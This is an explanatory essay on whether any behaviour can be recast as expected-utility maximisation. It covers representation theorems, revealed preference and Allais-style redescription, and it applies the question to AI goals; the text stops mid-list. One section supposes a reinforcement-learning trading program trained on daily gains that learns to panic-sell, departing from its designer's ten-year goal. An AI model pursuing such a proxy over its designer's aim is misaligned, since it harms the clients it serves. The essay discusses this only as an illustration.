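# Can any goal be recast as maximising utility? Revenge, panic selling and the modelling of AI goals

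## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises expected utility?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. According to its orthodox form, expected utility theory, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists also use the theory to describe and predict what people choose, and AI researchers use it to specify what a machine should do.

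Some behaviour seems to contradict expected utility theory. A woman whose business partner cheated her spends her savings on lawsuits and private detectives until he is ruined and she nearly is too. An investor watches the market fall for three weeks, then sells all his shares near the bottom. Both did badly financially. They may have failed to maximise utility, or they may have maximised something other than wealth, the partner's suffering in her case and relief from fear in his. A defender of decision theory can nearly always give the second explanation, and how good it is depends on what "maximising expected utility" means.

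### Acts, states, outcomes and lotteries

An act is something the agent can do. A state, as decision theorists use the word, is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and may be unsure about. An outcome is what the agent's choice leads to, as described in the model. Suppose the investor's shares are now worth 60,000 dollars. His decision looks like this:

| | Market recovers | Market falls further |
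|---|---|---|
| Hold | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Sell | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The cells of this table contain only sums of money. If the bottom row instead contained "60,000 and a night's sleep" and the top right cell "40,000 and weeks of dread", the choice would look different. Many disputes over whether an agent maximises utility are about how finely to describe outcomes.

If the states have known probabilities, an act is a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. With an even chance of recovery, holding is a lottery that gives 90,000 or 40,000, each with probability one half. Selling is a lottery with only one possible outcome. To prefer one option to another is, roughly, to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent prefers options with a higher expected number.

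### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

It is natural to think that utility comes first and preferences follow from it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the theorem they published in 1944, went the other way. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked which preferences anyone could describe as maximising expected utility. Their answer takes the form of four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states in roughly this way:

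- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery over A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of some third prize.

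All of these axioms can be disputed. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it had at the start and less money. For example, someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A ends up with A again and one dollar less.

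Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but the same people would cross a road, at a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence has the best-known counterexample, a pair of choices that Maurice Allais described in the 1950s and that many sensible people make.

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

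EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. This is a representation theorem: a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The preferences in question cover a very large set of lotteries, including every mixture of every other, and most of these are gambles that no one will ever face. The choices that a person makes in a lifetime are a small sample of the ranking that the theorem is about.

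The proof also suggests a way to measure utility, which Frank Ramsey had already proposed in 1926. We assign the investor's worst outcome, 40,000, a utility of 0 and his best, 90,000, a utility of 1. We then offer him a choice between 60,000 for certain and a lottery that pays 90,000 with some probability and 40,000 otherwise. He takes the certain sum when the probability is one half and the lottery when it is nine tenths. If he is indifferent at three quarters, the lottery's expected utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, so 60,000 must also have a utility of ¾ for him.

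With that number in hand, go back to the crash. If he thinks a recovery as likely as not, holding has an expected utility of ½ and selling has ¾, so he sells. Yet holding has the higher expected sum of money, 65,000 against 60,000. A man who cares only about money can therefore sell in a falling market and still maximise expected utility, provided that the drop from 60,000 to 40,000 matters three times as much to him as the rise from 60,000 to 90,000. (That describes a very cautious investor, though, and not obviously a panicking one.)

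The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If he had started with 1 and 5, the middle sum would have scored 4, because every new number is four times the old one plus one. Holding would then score 3 and selling 4, so he would still sell. Utility is therefore unique only up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing the scale or zero point doesn't affect how differences in utility compare, so "three times as much" in the last paragraph is meaningful, but "this outcome is twice as good as that one" is not. Nor can we compare two people's utility functions to conclude that the woman's wish to ruin her partner was stronger than the seller's wish to escape.

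Real investors do not know the probability of a recovery. Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by proving, from a longer list of axioms, that an agent's preferences between acts determine both a probability function and a utility function. On the standard interpretation, the probabilities represent the agent's beliefs and the utilities its desires. But separating the two requires a rich set of preferences. A single sale is equally consistent with an investor who expects the market to halve again and does not much mind risk, and with one who expects a recovery but cannot bear the thought of being wrong.

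### What the theorem leaves open

The four axioms do not refer to money, pleasure or the agent's own good. Hausman (2023) observes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people who consistently sought their own pain could satisfy the axioms of ordinal utility theory, which include completeness and transitivity, as easily as people who looked after themselves. The other two axioms, continuity and independence, restrict how an agent deals with probabilities but not what it may want.

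So the woman's preferences can satisfy the axioms, even if one thinks them foolish or wicked. Her worst outcome might be to spend everything and see her partner get away with it (utility 0), and her best to spend everything and see him ruined (utility 1). Keeping her savings and letting the matter drop falls in between. If she is indifferent between letting it drop and spending everything on a campaign with a one-in-four chance of ruining him, letting it drop has a utility of ¼. She would therefore give up her savings for a campaign with a 40 per cent chance.

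The word "utility" obscures this because it sounds like the name of something people want. Hausman insists that nobody seeks or accumulates utility, and that people maximise it only in the sense that they go as far up their own ranking as they think they can. The woman wants her partner ruined, and utility is not a further thing she wants.

When economists assume that people are selfish, they are adding to the theory. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out the three separate assumptions into which Sen divides selfishness: a person's welfare depends only on her own life and consumption, her only goal is her own welfare, and she acts only on her own goals. Revenge can violate any of these. If the partner's misery gives the woman satisfaction, her welfare depends on someone else's. If she expects no satisfaction but still wants him ruined, she has a goal besides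 her welfare. And if she would rather forget the whole thing but believes she owes it to the employees he also cheated, she is acting on what Sen calls a commitment, which may conflict with her own goals. A utility function that assigns a high value to the partner's ruin could fit her behaviour in all three cases.

### Two readings of a utility function

The same utility function fits these three very different people, so what we learn about a person from her utility function depends on how we interpret it. On the behavioural reading, the function only summarises her choices and implies nothing about what goes on inside her. On the psychological reading, it describes desires that cause her choices.

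The behavioural reading comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rid the subject of utility, which economists widely believed nobody could measure, and to work from observable choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what became of his programme, known as revealed preference theory. Economists later used it to show that if choices are consistent in the right way, some utility function would generate them, and then to construct such a function from a finite record of purchases.

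Its most uncompromising modern defence is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Their critics Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2012), say Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view, there is no fact about whether the woman wanted her partner to suffer or wanted the satisfaction of watching him suffer, unless the difference would affect some choice.

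Hausman defends the psychological reading. He holds that a preference is a ranking in the agent's mind that includes everything the agent regards as relevant to the choice, and that it causes choices only in combination with beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists also treat preference as a judgement that explains choice and is distinct from it.

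One of their arguments is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict his next meal badly. Another argument is that preferences can't explain choices if the two are the same thing. If preferring something just is choosing it, then "she ruined him because she preferred to" means that she ruined him because she ruined him. Hausman adds that a player in a game needs preferences between outcomes that only her opponent can choose between, so her own choices could not reveal those preferences.

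Some philosophers, including Thoma, still defend the behavioural reading. One of her arguments is that it lets economists apply their theory to agents without specifying how those agents make decisions. Beck replies that a psychological reading can do this too if it is functionalist, meaning that any internal state with the right causal role counts as a preference, whatever the state consists of. Dietrich and List agree, and argue that economists should believe in preferences for the same reason physicists believe in electrons, which is that their best theories refer to them. They also point out that someone can accept choices as the only evidence of preferences and still hold that preferences are distinct from choices.

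The functionalist answer seems right about generality, so "psychological" here need not imply a feeling or a brain. But something inside the agent must still play the part of a preference, and the representation theorem cannot establish that anything does. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, illustrate this with a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes taking on Moriarty's beliefs and desires while somehow keeping his own preferences between options. The theorem would assign him the same utility function as before, even though it would no longer describe his mind correctly.

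The choice of reading therefore matters for both the woman and the investor. On the behavioural reading, "She was maximising her partner's suffering" compactly describes what she did without explaining why. On the psychological reading, it is an explanation of why she did it, so it could be false.

### Who sets the measure for a machine?

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the idea of maximising, but in their version the agent's designer chooses the numbers. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A rational agent picks the action it can expect to score highest on its "performance measure", given what it has perceived, what it knew beforehand and what it can do. For a program that plays the board game Go, the designer might set this measure to 1 for a win and 0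 for a loss. For a self-driving car, it might be some weighting of safety, speed and comfort.

A performance measure is thus a standard by which someone scores an agent's results. It does not come from the agent's preferences, and the agent need not have any. A thermostat is an agent by this definition, and its maker can score it by how close the room stays to 20 degrees without assuming that it prefers any temperature.

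Systems that learn add a further complication. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, a reward function gives a number at each step, and training adjusts the agent to make the sum of these numbers large (usually with later numbers counting for less). Suppose a firm that wants its clients to be richer in ten years builds a trading program this way. Ten years is too long to wait for a score, so the engineers reward the program for each day's change in the value of the portfolio. During training, prices that fall sharply happen to keep falling, so the program acquires a strong tendency to sell after any sharp fall.

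It is easy to confuse the designer's criterion (wealth in ten years), the training signal (daily gains) and whatever the program itself now aims at, if anything. The program might aim at daily gains or low volatility, or it might have no aim at all, only a habit of selling. Suppose it sells everything at the bottom of a crash and the market recovers within weeks. It has done badly by the designer's criterion and missed the rewards that the recovery would have brought. But neither that criterion nor the training signal determines whether it failed at its own aim.

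### States, histories and policies

In this field, "state" means the condition of the world at one time, which differs from its meaning in the investor's table. An example for the trading program is "no shares, 60,000 in cash, price at 60". A history is the whole sequence of an agent's observations and actions, such as "bought at 100, watched the price fall for three weeks, sold at 60". Many histories can end in the same state. Someone who never owned a share and always had 60,000 in the bank is now in the same state as the man who panicked.

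A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it could meet. For an agent that can only sell or hold, "Sell everything if the price is more than 20 per cent below its highest point of the past month, and otherwise hold" is a policy. It specifies what to do in a crash even if no crash ever happens, so two agents can behave identically for years and have different policies. This policy also depends on history, because the agent's action depends on the past month's prices as well as today's.

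Revenge depends on history as well. A stranger who spends her own savings to ruin the same man for no reason brings about the same end state as the woman does, with one woman without money and one man without a business. Only the history includes the wrong he did. A utility function over end states must therefore give both cases the same number, so it cannot distinguish a wish for revenge from a wish to do harm. A utility function over whole histories can, but histories are described in such fine detail that one can fit such a function to any behaviour.

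## Can every behaviour be described as maximising something?

It can, if outcomes are whole histories, and the recipe for building the utility function is short.

### A utility function for any policy

Given a policy, we can assign a utility to every history that could occur. A history gets a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy produces only histories with a utility of 1, however its environment responds, so its expected utility is 1. An agent with a probability q of departing from the policy at least once has an expected utility of 1 − q. No history has a utility above 1, so following the policy maximises expected utility. An agent that follows it therefore also satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

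In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a version that awards 1 point for each step at which the agent acts as the policy would. He uses it to argue that an AI system's intelligence does not by itself show that it pursues goals. (If the agent's life can end early, step-by-step scoring might lead it to depart from the policy once to survive and collect more points. The all-or-nothing version avoids this.) Shah also explains that the axioms rule out little behaviour because most of them concern lotteries. In a world without chance, they require only that preferences between outcomes be transitive. If we observe only that an agent brings about one history rather than others, we can meet that requirement by ranking that history first.

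Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches its left arm, its right arm, its left arm again and then a leg, to no effect. The robot is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it makes exactly these movements in this order and 0 to all others. The research group AI Impacts (2021) concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any record of behaviour is consistent with the axioms, since the agent could rate that record above every other.

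For the woman from the last section, the construction assigns a utility of 1 to the histories in which her partner cheats her and she spends her savings on lawsuits and detectives. For the investor, it assigns 1 to the histories in which he follows the 20 per cent selling rule. Her function doesn't include her partner's suffering, nor does the investor's include fear. If she had forgiven her partner and taken up gardening, the construction would have assigned 1 to forgiveness and gardening instead. It therefore supports only the claim that she was maximising something, not that she was maximising her partner's suffering.

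We also can't use it to predict what she or the investor will do next, because we must already know the investor's policy to write down his function. Suppose we know only that he has sold once, at 60. A function that gives 1 to histories in which he sells in every crash fits that record perfectly, but so does one that gives 1 to histories in which he sells in this crash and holds in all later ones. By contrast, we set the last section's function over sums of money by a single indifference, and it implied that he would hold his shares if he thought a recovery likely enough. If he thought so and sold anyway, that function would be wrong.

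An even simpler utility function gives every history the same number, so all policies tie for first place and every agent is a maximiser. Giving 1 to histories that follow the policy and 0 to the rest is slightly better, because an agent that acts differently in any situation it has a chance of meeting will score less. But this doesn't hold for a policy that involves tossing a coin. If the actions for heads and tails both count as following the policy, an agent that always takes the action for heads scores just as well.

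All this applies only to the behavioural reading of a utility function. On the psychological reading, the construction would mean that the woman's overriding desire was to act exactly as she did, and that this desire caused her actions. We have no reason to believe that about her, and it is clearly false of the robot if its motors follow a fixed list.

### Definitional egoism

Economists argued about a version of this question long before anyone applied it to machines. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent is moved only by self-interest, although he did not think this was true of the people around him. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, suggests that the principle has survived partly because one can define a person's interests so that every choice furthers them. If she chooses x and rejects y, we say she has revealed a preference for x, and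 we define her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. She will then appear to maximise her own utility whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and notes that Joseph Butler was already preaching against it in the 1720s.

Some economists accept the definition openly. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* holds that we can deduce from a man's action that he acted to satisfy his most highly valued desires. By that standard, ruining herself served the woman's interests at least as well as any other use of the money could have. The blog post *Rational != Self-interested* (2014) objects that if everything were red, we might have no word for red. It proposes a second word, "selfish2", for behaviour that brings a person practical benefits without regard to the happiness of others. The woman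 isn't selfish2, because her campaign left her nearly bankrupt. A definition under which everybody is selfish obscures this fact, which is what seemed to need explaining.

Definitional egoism is slightly less empty than the construction with histories, because its outcomes are the options x and y, which can come up again. Someone who picks x over y and then promptly picks y over x has no fixed ranking of the two. Sen agrees with Samuelson that the theory has content, since observation could show that a person's choices are inconsistent. He still finds it "remarkably mute", because its explanations are circular in the way the last section described.

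He also doubts that anyone could test it in daily life. People like variety, so a man who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday has not contradicted himself. Tastes also change over time, and an observer can't easily tell a change of taste from an inconsistency. Sen guessed that a poll of economists in 1977 would have found some who thought the theory impossible to refute, some who thought it refutable but not yet refuted, and some who thought it obviously false.

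In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that the theory of utility maximisation puts no limit on what an agent may want for its own sake. If anything can be a final end, we can explain any action by supposing that the action, or one of its effects, was the agent's end, which makes the theory vacuous. Unconscious desires make the problem worse in her view, because there are no firm rules about when we may invoke them, so we can always find one that a self-destructive act satisfies.

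Piper argues that the same problem arises if we drop desires and speak only of choices, as the behavioural reading does. Either a person's behaviour is itself what she prefers, or it serves a preference she is hiding, and she maximises utility in both cases. If the woman publicly dropped her lawsuits, we could say that she preferred peace, or equally that she wanted her partner to lower his guard.

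Piper does not think that requiring consistency solves the theory's problem either. Suppose a man takes A over B, then B over C, then C over A. Because he made these choices one after another, a charitable observer can say that he changed his mind before the last, rather than that his preferences form a cycle. Piper quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote that the theory restricts only "a temporal cross-section of an agent's disposition to choose". An investor who swears in January that he will hold through any fall, then sells in March, also fits the theory. He had one ranking in January and another in March, and maximised utility in both months.

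Nobody can prove a person inconsistent to an observer who assumes a change of mind after every choice. But if the man goes round the same cycle twenty times, the observer has to assume that his changes of mind match the order of the questions, even when an experimenter shuffles them. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Piper cites, conceded only that one can always blame a change of taste without replication. The objection is therefore decisive against a theorist who lets preferences change whenever that would save the theory, but has much less force against one who says beforehand that preferences will stay the same for the next half hour.

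Piper doesn't want to abolish the theory, and allows that it may work well for investments, lottery tickets and insurance. She concludes that it can be informative only if it excludes some final ends, and that it then no longer covers all behaviour. Most economists would dispute that it has to exclude any ends, because their tests are informative due to a different restriction, which leaves people free to want whatever they like.

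### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The restriction is to define the outcomes before looking at the choices, and to exclude the agent's own acts from them. Suppose the outcomes are three final states, A, B and C. An agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need a utility function with u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. *A simple toy coherence theorem* also covers the opposite case, in which an agent's choices between final states contain no cycle. One can then rank the states so that each is above those it was chosen over, and assign higher utilities to higher-ranked states.

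If outcomes are whole histories, an agent with cyclic preferences can still be described as maximising utility. Plinthist, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. A utility function that ranks the histories in which it always makes these moves above all others fits its behaviour. One reply to *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post about such cycles, accepts that this also applies to money pumps. On this view, an agent that is content to keep paying a dollar for each trip round the cycle simply likes that strange history of the world, and orthodox decision theory does not rule out such a preference.

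Any behaviour can be described as maximising utility over histories, because a history includes the choices made in it. When an agent decides between A and B, one option leads only to histories in which it took A, and the other only to histories in which it took B. Two decisions share possible histories only if one leads to the other, and then a single plan covers both. So the rankings that different decisions require can never conflict. Rankings of final states can conflict, because the same state A may be compared with B in one decision and with C in another, and it must have the same utility in both.

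### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Economists have worked this out most fully for shopping. The outcomes are bundles of goods, and each observation consists of the prices and the bundle that the agent bought. Two definitions are needed:

- Bundle x is directly revealed preferred to bundle y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. If y cost less, the preference is strict.
- Bundle x is revealed preferred to bundle y if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from x to y.

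The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never buys y when x is cheaper.

Consider an agent with 10 dollars to spend on two goods. When the first good costs 2 dollars and the second 1, it buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second, or (4, 2) for short. When the prices are the other way round, it buys (2, 4). Both purchases cost exactly 10 dollars:

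| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Each bundle cost only 8 dollars when the agent bought the other, so the purchases violate GARP. At the first prices, the agent could have spent its 10 dollars on (3, 4), which is (2, 4) plus one unit of the first good. It bought (4, 2) instead, so if it prefers more to less, it must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). At the second prices, it could have bought (4, 3) but bought (2, 4), so by the same reasoning it must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2), which contradicts the first preference.

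Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that violations of this kind are the only obstacle, in a theorem that Hal Varian later put in terms of GARP. For any finite list of prices and purchases, the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good would have produced them. The function can also be continuous and concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less. Afriat's method is to look for a utility level U and a positive number λ for each observation such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

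Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ),

where pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle bought at s would have cost at the prices of t. The number λₜ acts as the worth of an extra dollar at t. If such numbers exist, one can build the whole utility function from them. In our example, the two conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

The theorem doesn't limit final ends in the way Piper wanted. The goods can be bread, heroin or donations to a monastery. It does assume that the agent prefers more to less. Without that assumption, a function that gives everything the same number would fit any set of purchases. It also assumes that the bundle is the whole outcome. A snob who enjoys buying whatever is expensive would make the purchases in the table. If we describe his outcomes as "(4, 2) when the first good is dear" and "(4, 2) when the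 first good is cheap", the contradiction disappears. Afriat's theorem can't settle whether we are entitled to include such circumstances in the outcome, for him or for a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake.

### Does generosity fit a utility function?

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the axiom to people who give money away. They recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses, and each divided tokens with an anonymous stranger at exchange rates that varied between decisions. One decision read "Divide 60 tokens: Hold at 1 point each, and Pass at 2 points each". Each point was worth 10 cents, so a student who held 40 tokens and passed 20 would leave both people with 4 dollars. The two "goods" were money for oneself and money for the stranger, and the exchange rate set the price of giving. Most students made eight such decisions, and 34 made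 eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid it out.

Some students gave tokens away, and average giving rose when tokens were worth relatively more to the stranger. Out of 40 tokens, the students passed 8 on average when each token was worth three times as much to themselves as to the stranger, and nearly 13 when it was worth three times as much to the stranger. Forty students kept everything in every decision. Twenty-five always equalised the payoffs, and eleven always gave the tokens to whoever would get more for them.

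Eighteen students, or 10 per cent, violated the axiom, but most of the violations were tiny. For 14 of the 18, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violations. The usual measure of a violation's size is Afriat's efficiency index, roughly the fraction to which every budget would have to shrink for the violations to disappear. The agent in our table scores 0.8, because each bundle it passed over cost 8 of its 10 dollars. Andreoni and Miller used Varian's threshold of 0.95. Only three students, 1.7 per cent of the total, scored below it, the lowest at 0.83, so the paper reported that the choices of over 98 per cent were consistent with maximising utility.

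That figure would mean little if almost any set of choices could pass. A single purchase never violates GARP, and neither do two purchases if one budget lies wholly inside the other. Economists therefore judge the power of such a test by how often somebody without stable preferences would fail it. A method due to Stephen Bronars simulates people who pick a random point on each budget line. Andreoni and Miller added a stricter comparison, in which each simulated person's choices come at random from those that real students made on the same budget. This guards against the possibility that real people cluster at points, such as keeping everything, where violations are rare. They simulated 50,000 people by each method:

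| Share violating the axioms | Eight budgets | Eleven budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 9% | 15% |
| Simulated, random points | 78% | 95% |
| Simulated, drawn from real choices | 76% | 86% |

So the students passed a test that most people choosing at random would have failed. Not everybody passes. Andreoni and Miller mention an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight goods, ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95 per cent of subjects violated GARP. In a similar study by Aurelio Mattei, between 30 and 50 per cent did. Evidence can therefore count against the claim that people maximise a utility function over bundles, and sometimes it has. (Researchers have since run tests of this kind on language models.)

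Andreoni and Miller also used their utility functions to predict choices that had not gone into them: how often people would cooperate in an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They predicted a cooperation rate between 6 and 22 per cent, and the actual rate was 20 per cent. This is a loose fit, but the construction with histories could not have produced any prediction.

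One part of the experiment bears on the woman's case. The 34 students in the last session also faced fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the stranger, and decided how many cents a token would be worth to both of them, from 0 to 10. Anyone who wants more money will choose 10. A student who chooses 6 gives up 40 cents to reduce the stranger's payment by $5.20. Eight of the 34 made at least one such sacrifice, mostly in divisions where the stranger was ahead. Andreoni and Miller found that four of the eight made choices consistent with preferences of the usual convex shape, and the other four did not. So a wish for someone else to have less, like generosity, may or may not fit a utility function.

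### Choices in situations that never arise

Defenders of expected utility theory often reply that the charge of triviality rests only on what the agent actually did. A utility function is supposed to fit what the agent would choose in every situation, including those it never meets. The same options appear in many of these situations, so the choices constrain each other. Suppose an agent must choose between each pair of three options. There are eight possible patterns of choice, and six of them fit a strict ranking. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ patterns, and only about one in ten million fits. On this view, being a maximiser is a demanding condition that few patterns of choice meet.

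The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the options stay the same from one situation to the next. The construction with histories starts from a whole policy, which covers every choice the agent would make, and still fits a utility function to all of them. Plinthist's cyclic agent also has a complete set of dispositions and a utility function. Including counterfactual choices therefore doesn't by itself make the claim that an agent maximises utility informative again. Someone must first fix the outcomes, coarsely enough that the same outcome can appear in different choices.

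After that, nearly all the content of a utility function lies in what it implies about choices the person didn't face. The woman carried out one campaign, which is consistent with any number of aims. If her outcomes are her partner's fate and her savings, the numbers in the last section imply that she would refuse a campaign with only a 10 per cent chance of success, and that she would call off the detectives if a fire destroyed his business first. If she would carry on anyway, that function doesn't describe her preferences, even though it fits everything she has done.

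Experimenters can reveal some of these choices. Andreoni and Miller's students made eight or eleven decisions knowing that only one would count, so they were in effect stating what they would do in each case. With a computer program, an experimenter can start an identical copy in every situation, so that no copy has made an earlier choice or had time for its preferences to change.

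## When is it legitimate to redescribe what the agent is choosing?

In 1993, Sen described a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when it holds only the small and the medium. No utility function over slices can reproduce both choices, because it would have to rank medium above small for the first and small above medium for the second.

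Her choices violate the contraction property, which says that an agent who picks an option from a set should still pick it when some of the other options are removed. Baccelli and Mongin treat this property as more basic than transitivity in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021). Transitivity restricts what an agent's ranking may look like, but an agent who violates the contraction property isn't choosing the top option of any single ranking.

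A natural reply is that the guest cares about more than the size of her slice. From the full plate she took "the medium slice, with a larger one left for somebody else". The smaller plate didn't offer her that, because the medium slice was the largest there. If we count that as a different outcome, the options on the smaller plate are no longer a subset of those on the full plate, and the contraction property doesn't apply. Redescription means describing outcomes more finely in this way, so that choices which seemed to break an axiom no longer do.

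Sen's other example has the same form. Someone who can either have tea with an acquaintance or stay away chooses tea, but she stays away if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Economists call both cases menu dependence, because what an option means to the agent depends on the other options available. The tea drinker changes her choice because she has learned something about her host from the offer, whereas the cake eater is following a rule that picks out a different slice on each plate.

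### Nothing, with regret

The most disputed use of redescription concerns the two choices with which Allais attacked expected utility theory in 1952. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered balls. The agent first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D, which pay these amounts in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
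| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably take A and D. She takes A because it makes her rich for certain. She takes D because C and D are almost equally likely to pay nothing, and the prize in D is five times as large.

Suppose she maximises expected utility over sums of money. Since she prefers A to B,

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

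and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Since she prefers D to C,

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever value we assign to each sum of money. By contrast, the investor who sold in the crash could be maximising expected utility, because a loss mattered more to him than an equal gain.

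The table shows where the trouble lies. A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. The two choices differ only in whether that shared payment is 100 million or nothing. Savage's theory includes an axiom, the sure-thing principle, by which a change in a payment that two acts share should never alter which of them the agent prefers. (It is a close relative of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and philosophers usually discuss the Allais choices in terms of it.)

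Mongin's *The Allais paradox* shows from the records of a 1952 Paris conference that Allais meant his choices as an argument about what a rational person may choose. Economists later treated them mainly as an experimental refutation of expected utility theory. Savage thought that anyone who chose A and D had made a mistake and should correct it. Redescription appeals to people who want to keep the axioms without calling the prudent person irrational.

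They point to what happens if ball 11 comes up. If she took B, she has nothing, and she gave up a certain 100 million. If she took D, she also has nothing, but she probably would have had nothing anyway. So they describe the outcome in B as "nothing, with regret". The utility of that outcome then replaces u(0) in our first inequality, and the contradiction disappears.

For example, winning nothing could have a utility of 0, winning 100 million 0.9 and winning 500 million 1. Without regret, B has an expected utility of 0.901 and narrowly beats A. If "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −0.2, B drops to 0.899 and she chooses A. D still beats C, by 0.100 to 0.099.

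### If every difference counts

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa considered this reply in 1968 and objected that, if we accept it, "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Tversky wrote that if nothing constrains how we interpret the outcomes, we can always interpret them so that the axioms hold, and expected utility theory becomes empty both as a description and as a norm. No choices could then refute the theory or count as mistaken under it.

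The philosopher John Broome showed how little it takes to reach this point with the example of a traveller called Maurice. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out Maurice's reasons in full. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. Going to Rome instead of climbing seems cultured to him, not cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, even though each of them makes sense.

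We can turn Maurice's circular preferences into a ranking by splitting one outcome in two. He ranks "home, without cowardice" first, then Rome, then the mountains, then "home, as a coward". The same method works for any circular preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. As with utility functions over whole histories, we can do this without knowing anything about the agent's reasons.

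Filipović redescribes the options of an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates Fiat when he sees it next to Volkswagen but likes it next to Renault. Few people would call this rational, but treating "Fiat next to Renault" and "Fiat next to Volkswagen" as different options removes the cycle in his preferences, just as including cowardice in the description removes Maurice's.

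### Three proposed limits

Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that lets Maurice and the polite guest through and stops Herb. Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) sorts their proposals into three. Each permits us to treat two outcomes as different only under a certain condition:

- Broome: they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- James Dreier: the agent actually prefers one to the other.
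- Philip Pettit: they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

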